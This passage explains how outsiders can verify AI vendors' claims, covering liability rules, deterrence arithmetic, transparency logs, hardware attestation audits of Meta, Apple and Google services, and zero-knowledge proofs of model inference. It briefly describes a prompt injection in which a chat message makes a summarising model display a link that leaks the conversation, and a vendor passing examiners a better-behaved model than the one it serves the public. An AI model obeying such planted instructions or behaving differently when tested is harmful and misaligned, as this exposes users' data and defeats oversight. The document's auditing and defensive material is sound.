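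Under the directive, a victim who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, or that the defect caused the damage, if the victim shows that this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption. Gaps in the evidence therefore hurt the company that withholds it instead of people like the subpostmasters, who suffered from such gaps under the English presumption.

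The directive covers products that companies put on the market after that date, so older software remains under the old rules. It also depends on each member state writing it into national law by the same day. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, because directives bind governments.

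The directive also provides compensation only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss or corruption of personal files. It leaves out breaches of privacy and discrimination, so it would not cover a phone that secretly copied its owner's messages or a biased hiring tool. Victims of a privacy breach can claim under the GDPR, which requires a company to show that it followed the rules, but they first have to suspect that something happened.

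### When a penalty deters a false claim

If outsiders can't check a claim, the law can at least punish vendors who turn out to have lied. The economist Gary Becker set out the logic in 1968. Suppose a false claim earns a vendor G, the penalty is F and the chance of having to pay it is p. The vendor's expected penalty is p × F, so a vendor that cares only about money will be deterred if

p × F > G, or F > G ÷ p

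If a false privacy promise brings in $10 million and the fine is $50 million, the vendor loses money on average only if its chance of paying it is above 20%. At 10%, the expected fine is $5 million, so the vendor still gains $5 million on average.

| Chance of having to pay | Penalty needed to deter a $10 million gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than $20 million |
| 10% | more than $100 million |
| 1% | more than $1 billion |
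| 0.1% | more than $10 billion |

A vendor is less likely to pay than to be discovered, because someone also has to prove the case and a regulator has to pursue it. If discovery, proof and pursuit each have a 40% chance of success, p is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%. For a promise about what happens on the vendor's own servers, discovery alone may be far less likely than that.

Penalties have limits too. A start-up can't pay $1 billion, and its managers may have left before the case ends. The GDPR caps most large companies' fines at 4% of a year's worldwide turnover. If a company has a 5% chance of paying, its expected fine is at most 0.2% of turnover, which it might well earn back by making a popular privacy promise. Volkswagen paid $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each of some 590,000 rigged cars. If the company had put its chance of being caught at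 one in ten, the expected penalty would have been $730 a car, before buybacks and compensation.

Vendors are not always fined for a first false claim. Workado, the seller of the AI-text detector, was ordered to stop making unsupported accuracy claims and faces penalties of up to $53,088 per violation only if it breaks that order. A company that expects only such an order for a first offence has little financial reason to check its figures beforehand.

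Besides fines, vendors risk losing customers, being sued and sometimes having their executives imprisoned. But customers leave and prosecutors act only after someone discovers the lie, so these expected losses also shrink as p falls. Raising p is often more practical than raising F. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of what it collects in large cases, which gives insiders a reason to report what outsiders can't see. Random inspections by a second audit team would also raise p.

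Very large fines may also lead vendors to replace specific promises with vague ones that nobody could prove false. If the law punishes only deliberate lies, managers may also be safer not investigating their own systems too closely. Liability without fault avoids that problem, because the vendor pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the defect.

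## Public logs and hardware that reports what it runs

Court orders and fines come after something has gone wrong, but Apple, Meta and Google have started to build evidence into their services so that a phone can check what a server is running before sending it any data. The checks form a chain from the source code to a machine in a data centre, and each link supports a different set of the six claims.

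### From source code to a running machine

A vendor can publish its source code and still give users a binary made from something else. Outsiders usually can't check this by compiling the source themselves, because compilers leave traces such as the time or folder names, so two builds of the same source differ. A reproducible build removes those traces, so anyone who compiles the source with the listed tools gets the same file, byte for byte. A mismatch points to a mistake or tampering. Signal, a messaging app, publishes instructions for checking its Android version this way. The check can't expose a corrupted compiler of the kind Thompson described if everyone uses that compiler.

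People check whether two files are identical by comparing their cryptographic hashes instead of the whole files. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, but the comparison has to cover all 32 bytes of the hash. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, imagine a rogue engineer who alters a server's start-up program so that it compares only the first four bytes. The altered program would behave normally in every ordinary test, but she could find a malicious file that matches after about 2³² (4.3 billion) attempts, which a computer can manage quickly. Matching all 32 bytes would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a 78-digit number.

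A hash doesn't help if the vendor gives researchers one hash and a targeted user another. A transparency log prevents this by putting every hash in a public record that nobody can change unnoticed. In a simple version, the log's keeper combines each new entry with a hash of everything before it:

D_new = SHA-256(D_old, new entry)

If two people have the same latest value of D, they have the same history, because changing any old entry would change every later D. Larger logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so a phone can confirm one entry among a million with about 20 hashes. If a vendor releases a bad version, the log keeps a permanent record of the release, though it can't prevent it.

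Remote attestation lets a phone check that a server is running a program listed in the log. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected part of the processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs a report containing the hash, using a key that traces back to the chip maker. The report also covers the key that the server will use to encrypt its connection with the phone. The phone sends its data only after checking the signature, finding the hash in the log, and confirming that the report is recent.

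| Link | What it connects | Claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build | Published source code and the binary | The code does what the vendor says, if someone reads the source |
| Cryptographic hash | A short name and one exact file | This copy, model or list is the one that experts examined |
| Transparency log | Everyone's copies, now and in the past | Everyone gets the same versions, and updates leave a record |
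| Remote attestation | A logged hash and a running server | The server runs that program, and its administrators can't read the data inside |

The last row covers only part of the claim about people, since attestation has no bearing on what reviewers do with reported conversations.

### One Scam Alert model, from Meta to the phone

WhatsApp's Scam Alert uses much of this chain. This optional feature runs a small AI model on the phone to look for scams in messages from people who aren't in the user's contacts. When a limited test version came out in August 2026, Meta described how a new version of the model reaches a phone.

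1. Meta hashes each of the model's files, including its weights. It lists the hashes in a manifest, along with the version number and the time, and then hashes the manifest.
2. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs the manifest's hash with a key that Meta does not hold. The signed hash goes into a public log, and Meta uploads the files to a download network.
3. The phone requests the model through a relay. The relay can see the phone's internet address but can't read the request, while Meta's server can read the request but sees only the relay's address. The phone also presents a token proving that it runs a genuine copy of WhatsApp, without revealing whose.
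4. The app checks Cloudflare's signature, finds the manifest in the log and rejects it if it is out of date. It then downloads the files and compares their hashes with the manifest. If any check fails, the app does not load the model.

Companies usually try a new model on some of their users first, which could give them a way to single people out. In Scam Alert, the phone assigns itself to a test group at random. Every test model has to be in the log. Each group has a minimum size and can grow but not shrink. To send a special model to one journalist, Meta would have to log that model publicly, and it would not know which request was hers.

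Apple's 2021 plan for photo scanning relied on owners to compare a hash on their phones with a published one. WhatsApp's Scam Alert makes the comparison automatically for everyone, and a second company, Cloudflare, has to sign the hash. But the app still does the comparing, so a doctored copy of WhatsApp could skip it. Cloudflare's signature also confirms only which model Meta submitted, not whether the model is any good.

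### How the usage counts leave the phone

Meta wants to know how often the model warns people and whether they then trust the sender or block and report the sender. The phone adds up these events and, at a random time when it is idle, sends the totals through a relay to a server with protected hardware. Before sending anything, the phone checks the server's attestation against the public log. Meta (2025) described the same check for Private Processing, an earlier service that summarises WhatsApp messages on Meta's servers.

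One protected program collects the totals from many phones. Another merges them, discards the individual figures, withholds any result with too few contributors and adds random noise. WhatsApp receives only the noisy totals. The noise is meant to provide differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect any result:

P(result with your data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your data) + δ

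Here δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Ignoring δ, if ε is 0.1, your data can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely. If ε is 10, the factor can be as high as 22,000, which is hardly any protection. The app rejects requests whose ε and δ are outside its built-in limits, and Meta has promised to show users the values, which they need to tell how strong the protection is.

### What outsiders could check in August 2026

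| Who can see it | What they can see |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The log of model versions |
| The user | A record on the phone of which messages the model flagged and which version it used, if the user turns this on |
| Selected researchers | An early copy of the Android app, and the model's weights |
| Promised for later | The server program that handles the counts, source code for the parts that affect privacy, a view of what the phone has sent, and a detailed technical paper |
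| Only Meta | The app's source code, and the reported conversations that the model learned from |

Meta is inconsistent about who can get the weights. It says it publishes them, but also describes giving them to experienced AI researchers through its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find flaws. A determined examiner could probably extract them anyway from any phone that uses the feature, then compare their hashes with the log to confirm that she had the same weights as other people. The researchers who studied TikTok and Instagram had no such assurance about the models they found.

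The log is strong evidence about the model, but Meta's main promise, that no message text leaves the phone for classification, depends on the app. If WhatsApp also sent messages somewhere by another route, every check on the model would still pass. Meta gave researchers the early Android version so they could test this promise, which they have to do by reverse engineering. The chain doesn't cover staff either. A user who marks a chat as trusted can choose to send WhatsApp the last five messages received, and no log shows who reads them.

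### What Apple and Google let outsiders inspect

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. In October 2024, Apple opened much of the system to outsiders, as *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes. Anyone with a suitable Mac can download the binaries of each release, check the log, run the server software in a virtual machine and modify it to see what happens. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious kind of attack. It also released source code for some important parts, including those that check attestations and filter what a server may write to its logs. For the rest of the code, researchers have to work from binaries they can't reproduce from source.

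Google disclosed less when it introduced a similar service a year later. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the company publishes the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before the programs handle any requests. An outsider who has only the hashes can tell that a program has changed, but not what it does.

The two services also differ in who checks the servers. An Apple device checks a server's attestation itself. A phone using Google's service relies on a key instead, according to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), a review that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. Google's internal systems let a server use that key only after checking its attestation, so the user has to trust Google's check.

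| | Apple, October 2024 | Google, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Server programs | Binaries of each release | Hashes of the binaries |
| Who checks the attestation | The user's device | Google's internal systems |
| Outside testing | Simulated server, source code for some parts, dedicated rewards | Commissioned audits |
| Planned | | Expert inspection of attestations, more access to code and binaries, rewards for flaws |

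Anderson and colleagues found that Google had protected users' data well against rogue employees, but that the data could still leak if "Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". They considered this unavoidable, because whoever builds the hardware that processes readable data can add a way to extract it, and Google builds its own AI chips. The flaws they highlighted were mostly minor. One might have let an attacker identify users by the timing of their requests, though Google replied that traffic from many users makes this difficult. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that runs part of the service.

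Apple originally made the chips in its servers. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some requests would go to Google's data centres, on hardware from Intel, NVIDIA and Google. Apple keeps a ledger of every machine involved. For any component that could leak users' data, the attestation must rely on hardware from at least two independent companies, so one dishonest chip maker could not falsify it alone. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, add that the software managing the host machines is open source. Apple promised to publish all the binaries and give researchers access to live servers, but said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

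### What reviewers found in Meta's Private Processing

Meta hired two security firms to examine Private Processing before its launch. Hess and colleagues, from Trail of Bits, spent 12 working weeks on it in February 2025. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that a team from NCC Group spent 115 working days on it in the first half of the year. Both teams could read Meta's source code.

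Trail of Bits found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Meta fixed 16 completely and four partly, and left eight that the reviewers considered minor. NCC Group found 21, of which Meta fixed 16. These are some of the problems that Hess and colleagues describe:

| Problem | What could have happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The server loaded some settings after the processor had hashed its software | An insider could run extra code on a server that still passed attestation | Fixed |
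| Attestation reports did not have to be new | Someone who broke into a server once could keep impersonating it | Fixed |
| The phone believed what a server reported about its security updates | A server with known flaws could pass as up to date | Fixed |
| The phone accepted entries from any of Meta's logs, including test logs | A malicious program could appear only in a log that nobody watched | Fixed |
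| Outsiders could not reproduce the server software | One engineer could hide a change that nobody was likely to find | Partly fixed |
| The log depended on Cloudflare's honesty | Cloudflare and Meta together could rewrite its history | Not fixed |

In the first four cases, the phone would have completed its checks and found nothing wrong. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), Trail of Bits attributes such flaws to how developers build and deploy these systems rather than to the basic idea, and expects other companies to repeat them. A vendor that advertises attestation but has had no outside review may well have similar gaps.

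The two firms found several of the same flaws, but neither caught everything. NCC Group found that the machine hosting the protected software could add extra network connections to it, which might have leaked private data. Meta also fixed this flaw, which is not among the 28 that Trail of Bits reported.

Meta's hash for a folder of private files covered the files' contents but not their names. An engineer could therefore rename the files without changing the hash and make the server use, for example, the instructions for short conversations on long ones. Hess and colleagues list the problem as resolved in their summary but as unresolved in the detailed entry, so it is unclear whether it was fixed.

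Meta chose and paid both firms, as the factories in Gujarat did with their auditors, but the published findings are unflattering. The larger limitation is that both teams examined software Meta was still developing, and NCC Group warned that the launched version might differ.

### Trust in the chip maker

A phone that accepts an attestation relies on the company whose key is used to verify it. Anyone who extracts the key from a single processor can sign false reports for a machine with no protection. AMD's certificates for individual chips last seven years, and Bakos Lang and colleagues found no way for AMD to revoke one. Meta therefore had to control which chips its system would trust, and according to Trail of Bits it now publishes the identities of its approved servers in outside logs.

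NCC Group's reviewers considered physical attacks on Meta's servers improbable, partly because of the special tools and skills required. Researchers published several physical attacks on such hardware in 2025 and 2026, some of which broke attestation. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract attestation keys from up-to-date Intel processors. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist such attacks.

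That position is reasonable if the threat is a remote hacker. It is much less reassuring to a user who doubts the vendor, because the vendor, or the company that hosts its servers, has physical access to the machines. Trail of Bits recommended locked enclosures, tamper-evident seals and records of who has handled each processor, but outsiders would have to take these on trust too unless independent inspectors could visit.

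Relays and random routing limit the damage from a compromised server. Suppose a service has 10,000 servers, an attacker controls one, and each request goes to a random server. Someone who sends 1,000 requests has about a 9.5% chance of reaching the compromised server at least once, and the attacker can't choose whose requests arrive there. This makes it hard to spy on a particular person, though the attacker can still collect messages from whoever happens to connect.

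### Who keeps the log and who reads it

Meta's system also depends on Cloudflare, which signs the log entries, and on Fastly, which runs the relay for Private Processing. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that both companies have contracts with Meta and not with WhatsApp's users. The reviewers think the companies stay honest because their reputations would suffer if anyone discovered that they had helped Meta spy on people, but this risk is a real deterrent only if discovery is likely.

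Unlike the formula above, the log that Hess and colleagues examined did not tie each entry to the one before. Cloudflare could therefore have shown two researchers different histories, and they would have had to compare every entry to notice. Meta replied that this would require two separate companies to cooperate, and that future versions would rely less on trust in any third party. In its description of Scam Alert, Meta calls the log tamper-evident but does not explain there how it works.

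A few companies do much of this work. Cloudflare also audits WhatsApp's log of users' encryption keys, as Meunier and Galicer describe in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. Signal has a similar log, which Cloudflare and Trail of Bits audit, according to SecurityWeek. Auditors like these can confirm that nobody has rewritten a log, but somebody else has to study the programs that the entries refer to.

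Public logs help expose problems only if someone checks them. Browsers use certificates to confirm that they have reached the right website, and public logs list these certificates. In 2015, Google found in such a log that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate company wrongly issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that belongs to Cloudflare. They appeared in public logs, but Cloudflare didn't notice until someone raised the matter on a mailing list, even though it runs a service that alerts people to unexpected certificates.

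Even someone who reads the log carefully may discover malicious code only after the server has copied many messages. Hess and colleagues judged Meta's system by a standard of "eventual transparency", which allows a server to run malicious code as long as someone is likely to discover it in the end. They asked Meta to commit to a maximum delay between logging a new version and releasing it for inspection, and to provide tools that would let researchers collect and check every version automatically.

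### Testing a model without seeing it

An attested program can also be harmful even if it exactly matches the one in the log. NCC Group warned that someone in a WhatsApp chat could write a message with instructions for the AI model that summarises the chat, causing it to display a link that exposes part of the conversation.

However, attestation can make test results more trustworthy. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, considers a public agency that uses AI to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may suspect that the agency changed the rules or altered her proposal. In Bicakci's design, protected hardware signs a record for each proposal. The record contains hashes of the original file and of the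 cleaned-up text given to the model, a hash identifying the model and rules, the time, and the resulting scores. An appeal board could then confirm that the agency had used the model and rules it declared. Bicakci stresses that the board would still not know whether the score was fair.

An attested audit applies the same idea to the examiner's questions. Normally, either the examiner reveals the questions to the vendor, which could prepare for them next time, or the vendor hands over its model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test that avoided both. Google DeepMind put a Gemini Flash Lite model and confidential test questions from outside organisations into protected hardware in Google's cloud, which hid the model's weights from the examiners and the questions from Google. Singapore's AI Safety Institute was among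 the partners.

The pilot ran on Google's computers, so its secrecy depended partly on Google's hardware and data centres. Lugani and Narjala report that customers of the cloud service used for the pilot can now have Intel, rather than Google, check the attestations, which reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. The method prevents a vendor from seeing the questions and adapting its answers to them, but a vendor could still submit a model that is better behaved than the one it offers the public. To rule that out, Google would have to show that its public service runs a model with the same hash as the one examiners tested.

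## Mathematical proofs about hidden programs and hidden lists

Google could use attested hardware to show that its public service runs the model the examiners tested, but users would then have to trust the chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof could show the same thing without special hardware. It lets anyone check that a statement about secret data is true without learning anything else about the data. Such proofs take little computation to check but a lot to produce, and each one covers only the exact statement the vendor chose to prove.

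### Committing to a secret

Suppose Ann wants to show after a football match that she predicted the winner, without revealing her prediction beforehand. She publishes the SHA-256 hash of the team's name combined with a long random number. After the match she reveals the name and number, and anyone can check that they produce the same hash. She can't switch teams, because she would have to find another name and number with that hash. The random number keeps her prediction secret until she reveals it, because without it anyone could hash both teams' names and see which one matched.

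Ann's published hash is a commitment. A vendor can commit to an AI model in the same way, by publishing a hash of its weights. It never has to reveal the weights if it can prove things about them.

### A proof about a coloured map

Suppose a vendor claims to have coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. It wants to prove this to an examiner without showing her the colouring.

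1. The vendor randomly swaps the colours, so that all the red countries might become blue, and commits to each country's colour separately.
2. The examiner picks one border at random.
3. The vendor reveals the colours of the two countries on either side, and she checks that they differ and match the commitments.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new swap and new commitments each time.

If the map has 20 borders and the vendor is lying, at least one border has the same colour on both sides. The examiner has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding it each round, so the vendor's chance of surviving 100 rounds is at most 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. After 300 rounds, that chance is at most about one in five million. The examiner learns nothing about the colouring, because each round shows her only two different colours in random order.

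In 1986 the computer scientists Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that this game can prove far more than claims about maps. A computer can turn the claim "I know weights that match this commitment and give this answer" into a map that someone can colour only if the claim is true. The map for an AI model would be impractically large, so modern systems use algebra instead.

### Checking a model's sums

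An AI model mostly multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5, the weights for the first output are 2 and 4, and those for the second are 1 and 6. The outputs are 3 × 2 + 5 × 4 = 26 and 3 × 1 + 5 × 6 = 33. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, checks many such sums at once by combining them with a random number z:

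26 + 33z = 3 × (2 + 1z) + 5 × (4 + 6z)

The two sides are equal for every z. If the vendor falsely claims that the outputs are 36 and 32, the two sides are equal only when z is 10. The vendor must commit to its outputs before z is chosen. Real systems can choose z from numbers more than 70 digits long, so a false answer has almost no chance of passing. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers normally takes a billion multiplications, but this check needs only a few million steps. In a real proof, the weights stay hidden.

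Some steps in a model, such as replacing every negative number with zero, are not sums. For these steps, the vendor uses a table of correct inputs and outputs and proves that every input-output pair in its calculation appears in the table.

Wang applied the method to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The prover works on small pieces of the calculation and merges their proofs until only one is left, so the final proof is no larger for a big model than for a small one. But the model first has to be converted to whole numbers, and the proof covers the converted model, which may sometimes give a different answer from the original.

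### What a vendor could prove

The survey *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes proofs about a model's answers, its training and particular properties of that training.

To prove that its replies come from a particular model, the vendor publishes a commitment to that model once and sends a proof with each reply. Otherwise, the vendor could keep a second, fairer model just for examiners, and no amount of questioning would expose it. If examiners test the committed model and every user's phone checks each reply's proof against the same commitment, the vendor can't switch models unnoticed.

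A vendor can prove how it trained a model by committing to the training data and proving that each adjustment of the weights followed the stated procedure. The maker of a scam filter could show that the filter learned only from a certain collection of messages, but not how the maker obtained them. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, because they can hide a backdoor.

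Other proofs cover narrower claims and take less computation. A vendor can prove that it limited each person's influence on the model and added the promised noise, or that the finished model reaches a claimed score on questions an auditor chose.

A vendor can also prove that its model meets a fairness threshold. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which participants post encrypted records on a public board. Anyone can then verify measures such as the gap in approval rates without seeing the model or the data. The system can handle more than 1,000 participants.

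The result of a fairness proof depends on the data chosen. Suppose a bank's model approves 35% of applicants with full-time jobs and 10% of those with part-time jobs, whatever their sex. The bank commits to a dataset in which 80% of the men and 72% of the women work full-time. The model approves 30% of these men and 28% of these women, so the bank can prove the gap is below 5 percentage points. But if only 40% of the women who actually apply work full-time, the model approves 20% of them, which is 10 points below the men's 30%. The proof is still valid because it covers only the dataset, not the bank's actual applicants. An auditor could reduce this problem by choosing the data.

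### What the proofs cost

Xia and colleagues collected performance figures that the developers of these systems reported, including checking times and proof sizes for some of them. The systems ran on different hardware with different security settings, so the figures give only a rough comparison.

| What the proof covers | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through 2,048 tokens of text | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds | | Under 200 kB |
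| A whole answer | GPT-2, 124 million weights | 0.34 to 0.47 seconds per token | 1 to 3.7 seconds | |
| A whole answer | Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 0.69 to 0.94 seconds per token | 1 to 3.7 seconds | |
| An answer | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 0.019 seconds per token | | 4.4 to 7.9 MiB |
| One step of further training | 3 to 13 billion weights | 122 to 249 seconds | | |
| A score on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds | |
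| Privacy protection for one training example | Up to 11.2 million weights | 0.34 to 8.5 seconds | | |

Proving that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, produced a 300-token answer (a couple of hundred words) takes about two minutes. Proving a training step takes about a thousand times as long as running it, so a 1,000-step run that takes four minutes could take 69 hours to prove.

Much of the overhead arises because AI hardware is built for numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many proof systems need numbers of about 256 bits. The prover also has to account for every intermediate value. For one training step of a model with 7 billion weights, this took 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fitted on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory only because the program handled one layer at a time.

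The Gemma 4 figure, which is far better than the rest, comes from a blog post by the company behind Attestable, the system that produced the proofs. Per token, Attestable was about 18 times as fast as the best GPT-2 result, on a model 250 times as large. It ran on a much more powerful processor, but that probably explains only part of the difference. At that speed, proving a 300-token answer would take about six seconds, and the computation required would no longer be much of an excuse for a vendor not to provide proofs.

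Even the slower systems could be useful to a regulator who needs only a few proofs. At 803 seconds per proof, a lender could prove in less than a day how its model reached 100 disputed decisions. Scaramuzza and colleagues also conclude that full proofs suit on-demand audits, and suggest methods that need less computation for a continuous stream of requests.

### Checking only part of the work

A vendor can avoid most of the computation that a proof requires by proving only a random part of what it did. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) reduced proving time from minutes to milliseconds this way in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*.

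An AI model calculates its answer in layers, and each number in a layer depends on numbers in the layer before. The vendor commits to all of these numbers. The user's device picks one at random from the last layer, and the vendor reveals it along with its inputs and their weights. The device repeats the calculation, then picks one of the inputs and checks it the same way. It continues back through the layers until it reaches the user's question.

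Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking numbers from random places in the model. But when two models gave different answers, their internal numbers usually differed only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would often miss the switch. Checking numbers along a path from the answer back to the question solved this problem. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, a language model, the method caught every substitute that behaved very differently from the promised model. The researchers also tried several ways of forging the numbers, and none worked.

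This method saves work but gives less certainty. A full proof covers every step, while this method is designed to catch a substantially different model and could miss a model similar to the right one. The failed forgeries are encouraging, but someone may find a forgery that works. The method also reveals some of the model's weights and internal numbers, so it isn't zero-knowledge.

Another approach is to prove a random sample of answers completely. In IMMACULATE, a system that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe, the vendor commits to its whole stream of requests before the sample is drawn, as in an election audit, and then produces proofs only for the sampled requests. If the vendor uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, 300 random proofs have a 95% chance of exposing it. If it cheats on one request in a million, the chance is about 0.03%. Sampling can therefore catch a vendor that cuts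 costs for everybody, but will probably miss one that singles out a particular person.

A user can also send the same question to two companies that run the same model. If their answers differ and at least one company is honest, a referee can find out which answer is correct. The referee compares their calculations at the halfway point, then keeps halving the part where they disagree. For a calculation with a billion steps, about 30 rounds narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the referee then checks.

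### Who offers such proofs

Companies already use zero-knowledge proofs for simpler statements. In 2025 Google began adding them to its Wallet app to let people prove they are old enough for a service without revealing their date of birth.

Vendors of AI models can mostly get proof tools rather than a finished service. Besides Attestable, there is DeepProve, made by the company Lagrange and the source of the GPT-2 and Gemma 3 figures, and ezkl, an open-source tool that Scaramuzza and colleagues used for some of their own tests. No large AI company is known to send a proof with its chatbot's answers, and users can't produce one themselves because only the vendor has the weights.

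### A valid proof of a wrong answer

Suppose a messaging service runs a scam filter on its servers, publishes a commitment to the model and sends a proof with every verdict. A user gets a text about an unpaid parcel fee, and the filter labels it safe. Her phone checks the proof and accepts it. The proved statement is:

*The committed model, given this input, returned "safe".*

She wanted to know whether the text was safe. If the filter misses 40 of every 100 scams, users receive a valid proof with each of those 40 wrong verdicts.

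The model's input may also be false. The recipient's phone has the text, so it can confirm that the proof covers the right message. But the model may also consider how many people have complained about the sender, and the service supplies that number. If the service enters zero for a sender with 500 complaints, the proof is still valid. The service could commit to its complaint records in advance, which would stop it from changing them for one message but not from keeping false records.

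A second program on the same server might copy the text into an advertising database. The proof would be the same either way, because it covers only one calculation. Attested hardware can rule out a second program in the protected part of the processor, but not a copy made before the text gets there.

### Proofs about a secret list

A list of image fingerprints is much simpler than an AI model. Apple's 2021 plan at least put the encrypted list on every phone, though only Apple had the key, as Educated Guesswork explains. Outsiders have even less to check when companies scan photos on their own servers. According to Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple’s Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021), ordinary scanning places "complete (in fact, blind)" trust in NCMEC, which compiles the American list.

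In *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication*, the Princeton researchers Kulshrestha and Mayer studied how to match images privately in encrypted messages. They then worked with Sarah Scheffler on *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023), which presents three protocols for the public to check such a system. The researchers call the protocols practical, efficient and compatible with existing designs.

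The public can verify that certain outside organisations approved the secret list, and does not have to rely on an auditor's visit as in Apple's plan. Colluding governments could still get past this check, as they could with Apple's two-country rule.

**The vendor proves that a lawful picture is not on the list.** A newspaper might want this proof for a photograph of a protest. *An Efficient Dynamic and Distributed RSA Accumulator* (2009) explains a general way to prove that something is missing from a list. Suppose the sorted list contains the hashes 12, 31, 58 and 90, and the photograph's hash is 40. The vendor commits to each pair of neighbours (12–31, 31–58 and 58–90) and then proves that 31–58 is one of them. Nothing on the list lies between two neighbours, so 40 can't be on it. If the vendor arranges the pairs in a tree of hashes, as large transparency logs do, the proof for a million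 pairs takes about 640 bytes.

This simple version reveals that 31 and 58 are on the list. If the list is secret, the vendor could hide them with a zero-knowledge proof. The vendor would also have to prove that the pairs form a single chain. Otherwise, it could cheat by committing to 31–58 as well as 31–40 and 40–58.

Such a proof covers one fingerprint, and a cropped copy of the same photograph might have another. Someone also has to think to request the proof. If a government hunting for the source of a leaked document listed a page that no newspaper had seen yet, journalists would not know to ask about it. The vendor can't answer questions about every picture, because people with abuse images could then find out which ones the filter would miss, so somebody has to decide which requests are legitimate.

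**Users eventually learn of false matches.** Without a notice, someone whose innocent photos matched by chance, and whom a reviewer then cleared, might never find out that a stranger had looked at them. If people shared these notices, outsiders could start to estimate the error rate without relying only on the vendor. The notices would be less useful when people disagree about what counts as a false match. Google's reviewers thought the flag on the San Francisco father's medical photos was correct, so a rule that relied on their judgement would not have produced a notice.

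Scheffler and colleagues write that trust in the list and trust in the implementation "cannot be fully resolved by technology alone". Their protocols can show who approved a list, but not whether they were right to approve it.

*Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google, proposes a different system that only blocks content or warns the user. Each entry must carry the signature of the organisation that supplied it, and every device must use the same list. The system uses cryptographic hashes, which make false matches practically impossible to forge, but changing a single pixel gets a picture past the filter. It also can't prevent a list keeper from adding something harmless, but it gives anyone whose content it blocks a signed record that a judge or journalist can verify from public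 information.
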